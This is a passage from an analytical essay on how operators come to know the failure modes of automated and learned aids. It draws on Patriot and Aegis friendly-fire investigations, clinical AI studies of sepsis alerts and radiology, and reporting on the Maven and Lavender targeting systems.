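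Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because an attacker could also send a civilian code or no code. He also doubted that the false reports of a descent had been decisive. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last of those reports "may have been pivotal". Both relied on the same recordings and testimony, which could establish what the captain heard but not what he would have done if he had heard something else.

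### The order to bring the launchers to ready

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The commander of the Army's air defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how this could have happened, and John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there with long experience of Patriot, led the work. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the campaign. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the friendly aircraft. That is 18% of the engagements, but with so few, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

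*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes in which crews can operate the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out possible threats and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where shooting down the wrong thing was a minor concern. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may also be many friendly aircraft.

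When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 war, Scuds arrived too fast for people to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results and began to rely on that mode.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Crews were allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. After this mistake, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so they ordered the launchers onto standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody made a launcher ready.

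This precaution contributed to the next accident. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare for a possible shot. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

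In automatic mode, standby was the only thing preventing a launch, so an order that sounded like preparation was really an order to fire. Hawley says the director either didn't know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Training would help a director who didn't know, but one who forgot would need a reminder on the screen, such as "launchers will fire when ready".

The crews also didn't know that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Earlier tests had shown this, but according to Hawley, the information was never included in operator training or tactics. Users continued to believe that the system wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile, and the units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". A crew who knew about the problem would have had a reason to question both tracks, although they would still have needed the time and means to check them.

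Requiring a person to approve each shot wasn't enough to prevent such mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified track. They are presumably referring to the Tornado, since Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode when they fired at the F/A-18.

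### Brittle algorithms and crews

Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators have to handle those situations instead, and they may not be prepared for them. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if somebody at the controls has the power to stop it.

An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of teaching judgment. Hawley thinks such drills make the crew brittle in the same way as the algorithms, because the operators perform well until something happens that the drills didn't cover. The general who asked for the investigation described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Operators have to stay alert through the boredom, which people do badly.

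Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long it took to qualify for this and similar jobs:

| Operators | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officers | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operators | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officers | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controllers handling flights between airports | 28 to 40 months |

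The American Patriot figures are estimates based on conversations with experts, and more than half of the enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. Israeli training was so much longer that the American training looks hurried, though this doesn't prove that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

Hawley disagrees with Wood about what the extra training should contain. Hawley thinks operators often need deep knowledge of a complex system, including how its algorithms determine its actions, to intervene properly. Hawley and colleagues recommend telling operators how reliable the automation is, what causes its failures and which conditions make them more likely. They want operators to trust the system in some situations and doubt it in others.

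The two shootdowns support teaching operators about failure patterns and system state much more than they support teaching mechanisms. The crews apparently hadn't learned that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so nobody can tell whether learning this would have been enough to prevent the shootdowns. A tactical director who knew exactly how the algorithms recognised a ballistic missile could still have given the fatal order if he didn't know which mode the batteries were in.

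Later events also support Hawley's position, since training on past failures apparently didn't prepare crews well for new ones. The Army added scenarios resembling the 2003 accidents to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But in later tests of new Patriot software, Hawley reports, crews still had similar incidents, especially when the tests departed from the script and presented unfamiliar situations.

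Either a better understanding of the mechanism or more practice with varied surprises might have filled that gap. The Army hadn't made the courses much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley and colleagues warn that once a particular surprise enters the training programme, crews can learn it as a routine. They also admit that even well-prepared operators may fail to trust the system selectively.

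### Army and Navy practice

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things. Both can identify incoming objects, recommend targets or fire without a human command, while a person can stop an automatic engagement. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services used them:

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A mode in which the system assigns an identity to each track | Separate rules that the crew can switch on singly or together |
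| Official preference | Automatic engagement as the default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people, with several sailors helping to identify a track |
| Attitude in training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |

They conclude that the Army encouraged a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people, and that either approach can end in disaster. The comparison shows that the technology alone doesn't determine how crews use it. Because the two services face different threats, we can't tell from it which approach is safer. For example, a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time for several people to discuss what it is.

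In this comparison, Kahn and colleagues also give Aegis too much credit when they write that the system on the *Vincennes* identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded a civilian code and a steady climb, and the crew still had to work out what these meant. In his review of the investigation, Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

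The Navy's warnings about faulty equipment come from a 1991 training manual, so they can't explain how the crew of the *Vincennes* behaved three years earlier. The manual says that IFF equipment may well be working improperly and that if an aircraft doesn't reply, the crew should send other aircraft to investigate. If there isn't time, they must assume it is an enemy. A sailor who knows that the equipment sometimes fails could still fire at a friendly aircraft by following this instruction.

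### The *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg* carried Aegis and was helping to protect the carrier from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out.

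TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' findings on the equipment. The IFF system had failed intermittently in several ways. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

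According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Many on the ship also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" that the IFF system and the data link were working properly.

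A missing reply is evidence only if the equipment works. In the earlier example of soldiers with transponders, a silent figure had only a 9% chance of being a friend when friends and enemies were equally common. If the equipment is broken, friends don't reply either, and the chance stays at 50%, as it was before the query. An operator who doesn't know about the breakdown will wrongly treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy.

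The most important thing the operators didn't know about the machine was therefore its current state. Other sailors on the ship had seen the IFF fail often enough to describe the failures to investigators, but news of them hadn't been properly passed up the chain of command. A line about the failures in the handover notes might have been more useful that night than a course on transponders. Navy officials later said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that they had since worked to correct the software.

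Many other problems had nothing to do with understanding the equipment. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, according to TWZ. One official told investigators that an earlier group exercise had lasted only two days and that they had never had a chance to learn from it. For almost five minutes after a pilot radioed, "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch overseeing the engagement gave no order to cease fire, Air Force Times reports.

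The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They said he had "low situational awareness", his team couldn't help him regain it, and his decision was wrong given all the information he had. They also faulted the crew for trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That trust doesn't fit well with the picture of a service biased towards human judgment, although one crew can't represent the whole Navy.

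The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the faulty IFF system or the data link. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the crew needed more practice as a team, and might not think to tell each new watch which equipment was broken.

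### What investigators can establish

Investigations are useful for showing how a missing piece of knowledge contributed to an accident. Dhahran is the clearest example because arithmetic explains the tracking failure. Any Patriot with the same software would have looked in the wrong place after running for 100 hours, whoever was operating it. GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program without having to guess what anyone was thinking.

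The human causes are much less certain. Investigators know the outcome, so clues that were faint at the time look obvious to them. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

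Hawley can partly answer the same charge of hindsight, because he warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But Hawley acknowledges that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. A warning that crews will trust a system too much is also likely to come true somewhere, given enough years and crews.

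A more serious limitation is that investigators seldom examine the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose that crews were unaware of a fault in three out of four accidents. To find out how much this ignorance raises the risk, one also has to know how common it is in general:

$$\frac{P(\text{accident} \mid \text{unaware})}{P(\text{accident} \mid \text{aware})} = \frac{P(\text{unaware} \mid \text{accident})}{P(\text{aware} \mid \text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{aware})}{P(\text{unaware})}$$

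The accident reports would look the same whether crews were unaware of such faults on one watch in ten or on three watches in four. In the first case, ignorance makes an accident $3 \times 9 = 27$ times as likely. In the second, the ratio is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, so ignorance makes no difference to the likelihood of an accident.

More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting in the region, and officials found the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem across the fleet. Some crews may have known about the fault and worked around it, while others may have been unaware of it and avoided an accident by luck. Investigators would learn far more about the value of knowing a system's state by comparing these two groups than by conducting another investigation of the one ship that fired.

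The services could collect much of this evidence without waiting for an accident. The recordings from the *Vincennes* let investigators compare each report with what was on the screen, and the services could make the same comparison after an uneventful watch. Data from the Israeli crews' recorders revealed Patriot's clock error two weeks before the error led to any deaths.

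## Interviews and field studies of people who use learned aids

Interviewing operators or watching them work is a more direct way to learn what they know than reconstructing it after an accident. Most researchers who have studied learned systems this way have done so in hospitals. Before using an aid, the doctors and nurses mostly wanted to know its limits and what data it was trained on. When it contradicted them about a particular patient, they wanted to know why. They seldom asked for a full account of how it works. Researchers have rarely tested whether this information helps people anticipate errors.

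### Getting to know a new colleague

In *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its "point of view" and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely can allow for that without knowing how the colleague reaches each judgment.

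The system learns how severely to grade largely from the doctors who labelled its training data, so the pathologists wanted to know who those doctors were. If the doctors graded severely, the system probably will too. A pathologist can predict this without knowing anything about neural networks.

### What clinicians ask for and what they have time for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care and emergency departments of a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked each clinician to imagine a learned system that warned about a patient who hadn't seemed to be in danger. The system either predicted cardiac arrest within minutes or ranked arriving patients by urgency.

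The clinicians wanted to know which variables had led to the warning, so that they could compare them with their own reasoning. They also wanted to know how certain the system's predictions were and where it might fall short, such as when it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it performed poorly. One senior doctor wanted to see the equation and its weights, but thought that too much detail wouldn't help.

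They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This purpose differs from finding errors, because a persuasive explanation could serve it even if the prediction were wrong.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at an American community hospital in 2018 and 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. TREWS is a learned system that warns of sepsis, in which the body's inflammatory response damages its own organs. Its screen listed the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones, much as the Toronto clinicians had asked. But the staff had little time to explore such features, and they didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They had learned how TREWS behaved by watching it with different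 kinds of patient, and they also relied on colleagues' recommendations and on studies of the system. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the developers had tested it on patients like the doctor's own.

None of the 20 interviewees fully understood the machine learning in TREWS. The system combined many measurements with the patient's history into a single risk score, but some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Henry and colleagues found that such gaps in understanding did not greatly hinder use of the system, but the gaps could still make its errors harder to anticipate. For example, a nurse who thinks the system uses thresholds might dismiss an alert about a patient whose measurements are all only slightly abnormal. The interviews couldn't show whether staff who understood the system better were also better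 at recognising false alarms.

Experience with TREWS also teaches some failures much better than others. In a later evaluation at five hospitals, it detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. If both figures applied to the same patients, 100 cases of sepsis would come with 82 correct alerts, 18 misses and

$$\frac{82}{0.38} - 82 \approx 134$$

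false alarms. Staff have to deal with every false alarm, but a missed case looks at first like any other patient without an alert. After six months they may know very well which patients set off false alarms and hardly anything about which cases the system misses.

The developers had also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone, because clinicians wanted something they could verify. A nurse who doesn't know this might be wrongly reassured when there is no alert early in an illness, a mistake that one sentence in the training could prevent.

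These interviews probably give a favourable picture. The hospital had an unusually high rate of use, the interviewees were regular users who had agreed to talk, and the research team included some of the system's developers. Staff who had stopped using TREWS might have said more about its opacity.

### When the aid contradicts the expert

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019 and observed more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each used a different neural-network tool. One marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without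 an explanation and usually differed from theirs.

In all three departments, users wanted reasons for individual outputs. A breast radiologist couldn't see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. Pediatric radiologists wondered whether the bone-age tool was using the wrist, because if it was, they might disagree with its estimate.

They also had good performance figures, but these didn't prepare them for the disagreements. In published tests, the bone-age tool had matched radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. At this hospital, its age estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, since two people can disagree by a year about a child's bone age and still agree that it is normal.

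Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the tool's results. They zoomed in on the marked area, adjusted the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and looked at earlier scans. When the tool suggested three nodules that one radiologist hadn't marked, he accepted two and rejected the third.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists examined the scan rather than the tool. They checked whether a marked spot looked like a nodule but never found out why the tool had marked it. A lung scan offers many ways to make that check. The children's radiologists had only one X-ray and a textbook to compare it with, so they looked at the same images again and rarely changed their minds. The breast radiologists spent less than three minutes on each patient and dismissed most of the unexpected marks after a brief look.

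Some radiologists had learned failure patterns. One lung specialist recognised when the tool had marked bone that resembled a nodule, and a breast specialist expected it to mark normal scars. This knowledge saved time, but Lebovitz and colleagues lacked the long-term patient outcomes needed to tell whether the radiologists were dismissing the right marks. A radiologist who has correctly ignored hundreds of marked scars might also ignore a cancer next to one.

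Explanations might have made the radiologists look more carefully. *Unlocking the black box*, which drew on 28 interviews and on observations of clinicians in Norway and Egypt, reports that explanations led clinicians to question AI results more. But questioning results takes time, which the breast radiologists didn't have, and the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. So the fact that doctors want explanations is weak evidence that explanations would improve their diagnoses.

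### Different jobs, different questions

Outside medicine, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. They compiled the answers into a "stakeholder playbook", which lists what people in different roles want to know. These are some of its entries:

| Role | What they wanted |
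|---|---|
| Lawyers | The system's biases, assumptions and limits, and a look "under the hood" |
| System integrators, who connect it to other systems | A detailed technical explanation |
| Trainers | Many borderline cases, and enough understanding to explain the system to others |
| Policymakers | Limitations and weaknesses, with demonstrations |
| End users | How the system processes its data, a chance to experiment with it, and access to its developers |

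Only three interviewees explicitly said that they wanted explanations of how the AI works, and four said that they or others could do without the technical details. Yet 11 said that they or others sometimes need to examine those details. Interviewees asked about data more often than about inner workings. They wanted to know what data the system was trained on and whether it matched the situation in which they would use the system.

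Many also liked to "poke around" by changing the inputs and watching what happened. This could reveal a weakness much faster than waiting for a case that exposes it, provided the user knows the correct answer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people need to know how a system fails and misleads them as much as how it works. In their example, people who know that idioms cause trouble for machine translation can anticipate the mistakes.

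The entry for end users is less reliable than it looks. Only four of the 18 interviewees described themselves as end users, and none of the four worked mainly as an end user at the time. Interviewees also talked more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs. The consent form may also have influenced them, because it introduced the topic by describing AI systems as "black boxes" whose internal workings nobody can see.

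### Knowledge that users can't put into words

Interviewers can learn only what people can tell them. A nurse who has seen hundreds of sepsis alerts might sense that one is false but not be able to say why, much as Wood couldn't teach a stranger to recognise his dog's sniffs. Users can also confidently state a rule that is wrong, like the player in the assembly-line game who at first suspected only small *red* circles.

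Henry and colleagues asked the clinicians to describe how TREWS works as they would to a coworker. This question was a good way to discover the mistaken belief in thresholds, but someone could answer it badly and still be excellent at predicting false alarms.

Researchers could test this more directly by showing clinicians the records of past patients, with the system's output hidden, and asking which patients the system would get wrong. They could compare experienced users with newcomers who had only read the manual. If the experienced users did better but couldn't explain their choices, they would have knowledge that is missed in interviews and hard to convey in a manual. If they did no better, they would be wrong to think they can sense when the system fails.

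### Labels, lessons and reminders

Knowledge that people can put into words is easier to pass on. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label that tells clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. Like a drug leaflet, the label could warn of known problems, such as an X-ray system's errors on patients who have no chest drain. But clinicians would have to read the label and remember the warning when such a patient arrived.

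Hospitals can also teach staff in person. The doctors and nurses interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to learn how the developers had built a planned sepsis alert, which factors it used and how to respond to it. Those who already had some experience or education in the subject had a much more favourable view, which could make them more willing to use the alert without making them better at judging it. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) wrote in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* that researchers still didn't understand how best to introduce such systems to people without a technical background.

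*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence on what users remember. The team prepared introductory slides for a prostate cancer system, based on what pathologists had asked for in the earlier interviews. At first, the developers couldn't answer all the pathologists' questions. They had no figures for difficult cases such as crushed tissue, because nobody had labelled those cases in the data, and knowledge of the system's odder mistakes was scattered among the engineers.

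Accuracy figures alone didn't help the pathologists much either, because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the system with general pathologists and found that it was better at telling the mildest cancers from the next grade up. Pathologists tended to grade these mild cancers too severely. According to the slides, anyone hesitating between the two grades should consider the system's answer carefully if it chose the milder one. Many pathologists called this advice about their own pattern of errors the most useful thing in the slides.

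The slides also briefly explained how the system works. It had learned visual patterns but no biology, so it might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. A few pathologists said knowing about its limitations and quirks made the errors less startling. Such knowledge may prevent needless distrust, but it could also create unwarranted trust, as it did among the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study.

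Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the system over eight weeks, and received a short summary of the slides each week. Of the 17 who completed the final survey, nine mentioned the advice about mild cancers and eight didn't. Their average accuracy, measured against specialists' grades, was as follows:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% |
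| Didn't mention it | 69% | 72% |

The two groups differed significantly only when they had the AI, which suggests that the advice helped and that the first group weren't simply better pathologists. But Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the study, and careful people might both remember advice and use an AI system better. Some may have remembered the advice because it had helped them, and others may have followed it without mentioning it in the survey. Still, if nearly half of the pathologists didn't mention the most important advice after weekly reminders, a label they read once is unlikely to work better.

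Staff also can't learn from a developer's label how well a system is working in their own hospital, but local monitoring could show them. TREWS prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert, and in the five-hospital evaluation they did so for 89% of alerts. A hospital could use these records to find the wards or types of patient with the most dismissed alerts and then warn the staff. It would have to check some of the dismissals, because clinicians can dismiss a true alert. It would also need to review patients who had no alert, since the records don't include the cases that TREWS missed.

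Monitoring would have to start over when the software changes. Under the American rules that Lebovitz and colleagues describe, an approved medical system can't keep learning in use, but the manufacturer can install approved updates. The lung and breast tools had both received many updates before the study began, and any of them could have changed the false alarms that radiologists had learned to expect.

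### Years of practice with a blood-clot detector

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how 389 radiologists used a learned aid that looks for blood clots in the lungs. A large American hospital system introduced the aid at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers analysed 117,063 scans. When the aid finds a clot, it moves the scan to the front of the queue and shows the suspicious area with a heatmap.

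Radiologists rejected 30% of the system's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned from seeing whether the patients had clots, or may have gradually come to defer to the system too much.

A hypothetical example shows why the rejection rate can't settle this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 positive findings are wrong. The same fall from 30 rejections to 12 could hide either of these changes:

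| | Wrong findings rejected (out of 20) | Right findings rejected (out of 80) | Total mistakes by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| Second year, if they learned | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Second year, if they became too trusting | 2 | 10 | 28 |

Later scans of the same patients provide only a partial check. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the system hadn't found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the system. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients had a follow-up scan in that time, and those patients were probably not typical.

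Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. If experience had taught everyone the same failure patterns, their rejection rates should have been closer together.

Radiologists' agreement with the system did not rise or fall steadily with the attention they paid to its alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured attention by how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over an alert, as recorded by the software. Those who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the positive findings, as did those who hovered over about 45%. Those who hovered over 26% agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the system, while those who hovered most actively checked its findings. Two radiologists can therefore reject the same share of findings for different reasons, and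 perhaps only the one who checks them knows anything about when the system fails.

Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the system, although each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month. This is evidence against any large harm from overreliance, but a few extra missed clots or unnecessary treatments wouldn't show up clearly in overall death rates. To find out whether the radiologists had learned anything, the hospitals could ask specialists to reread a random sample of the flagged scans from each year without seeing the system's answer or the original diagnosis. The results would provide real numbers for the table above.

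## Learned targeting aids compared with older automated weapons

Armed forces seldom let researchers watch their staff use learned aids, as hospitals sometimes do, so public knowledge of learned targeting aids comes mostly from journalists, anonymous officers and a few official statements. The two best-documented aids are Maven, an American system that finds objects in images, and Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated people. Users of both knew some specific ways the aid failed, but only Maven's users seem to have been able to do much about those failures.

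### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines many sources of intelligence and marks possible targets. People still choose the targets, and the system passes their choices to units that can fire at them.

Most of the public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for a book on the project. One was its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, who talked about his aims but not about operations. The figure for Somalia in this table comes from a review of the book, Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, and the rest come from Manson's interview with The Wire China:

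| Where | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of the detections were wrong |
| The Philippines | Accuracy fell to 30% or lower against a mostly green background |
| Ukraine, early in the 2022 invasion | Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms missed tanks and objects in snow, and couldn't tell when a tank had lost its turret |
| Ukraine, after retraining on local satellite images | Scores began to recover (no figure given) |

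These numbers are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 30% could mean that the system missed 70% of the tanks, or that 70% of the things it marked weren't tanks. In the first case an analyst should search the unmarked parts of the image, and in the second, check the marks. As with the sepsis alerts, operators will discover false marks much sooner than misses. Maven's developers also had no measure of how well people did the same job. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

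*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the best account of how users learned about such failures. Emelia Probasco's team at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed soldiers and contractors who had developed Maven with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The soldiers had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers worked with them to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco doesn't name the people who described this or show how many bad detections the soldiers accepted before switching an algorithm off.

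Maven's users could learn quickly because they could see both the image and the weather. They trained in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where somebody knew the right answer. Engineers from the companies worked beside them, and a new round of development and testing began every 90 days. The users were a bit like Wood's dog handlers, but they could also ask for changes to the system.

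However, this unit was unusually committed, and Probasco chose it as an example of success. The first special operators to receive Maven's algorithms in Somalia found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor later helped them find some uses for the algorithms.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender's users had no picture to compare with its rating of a person. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

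About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged 90% of them correct. According to the sources, the army then told officers to treat Lavender's choices more or less as orders. A senior officer, "B.", described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In an official reply, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and cited directives under which analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets.

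The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but they may disagree less about the human check. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true if people didn't follow the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also observes that the military doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

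The denial about prediction is harder to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which "Col. Yoav", the head of a military data science and AI centre, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. But the lecture may have been about a different system, and as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the military's systems.

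If the officers are right, a 10% error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The true number may well have been higher. According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), American and Israeli estimates before the war put the membership of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, the number of people wrongly marked would have been at least

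$$37{,}000 - 30{,}000 = 7{,}000,$$

or 19% of the list. This is a rough comparison, because the list also included members of Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low.

A lower threshold could explain a higher error rate. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. A broader definition of "Hamas operative" also brought in police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff drew their sample under stricter settings, the 90% figure no longer applied once the settings changed.

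The officers knew a good deal about how Lavender failed, and an analyst could quickly learn the errors they knew of. It confused militants with their relatives, with people who had the same name and nickname, and with police and civil defence workers who communicated in similar ways. It also marked people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

One source who had worked with the data scientists also knew why some of these errors were likely. The training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, so the system would tend to pick out civilians with similar habits. Someone who knew this could have predicted such errors before seeing any.

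This knowledge could not protect anyone if officers checked only whether the target was a man. According to B., a common error happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would pass that check. The officers needed permission and time to find out who had the phone. One source said that it wasn't worth spending time on junior militants and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

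ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI presents this as a bare minimum, and the use of Lavender shows that even a longer review can be inadequate. Officers who spent 20 seconds on each target used the time for a check that couldn't reveal most of the errors they knew about.

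### Recent use in war

In 2026 the United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war against Iran. The clearest official statement comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, head of the American command for the region. CSET quotes him as saying on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days. He described the tools only as "advanced AI tools".

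The evidence that Maven was one of them comes from reporters. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven supported the operations, along with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude sped up parts of the process but didn't find targets in images. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If one analyst spent ten minutes checking each of those 5,000, the number of analysts at work at any moment, day and night, would have to be

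$$\frac{5{,}000}{24} \times \frac{10}{60} \approx 35.$$

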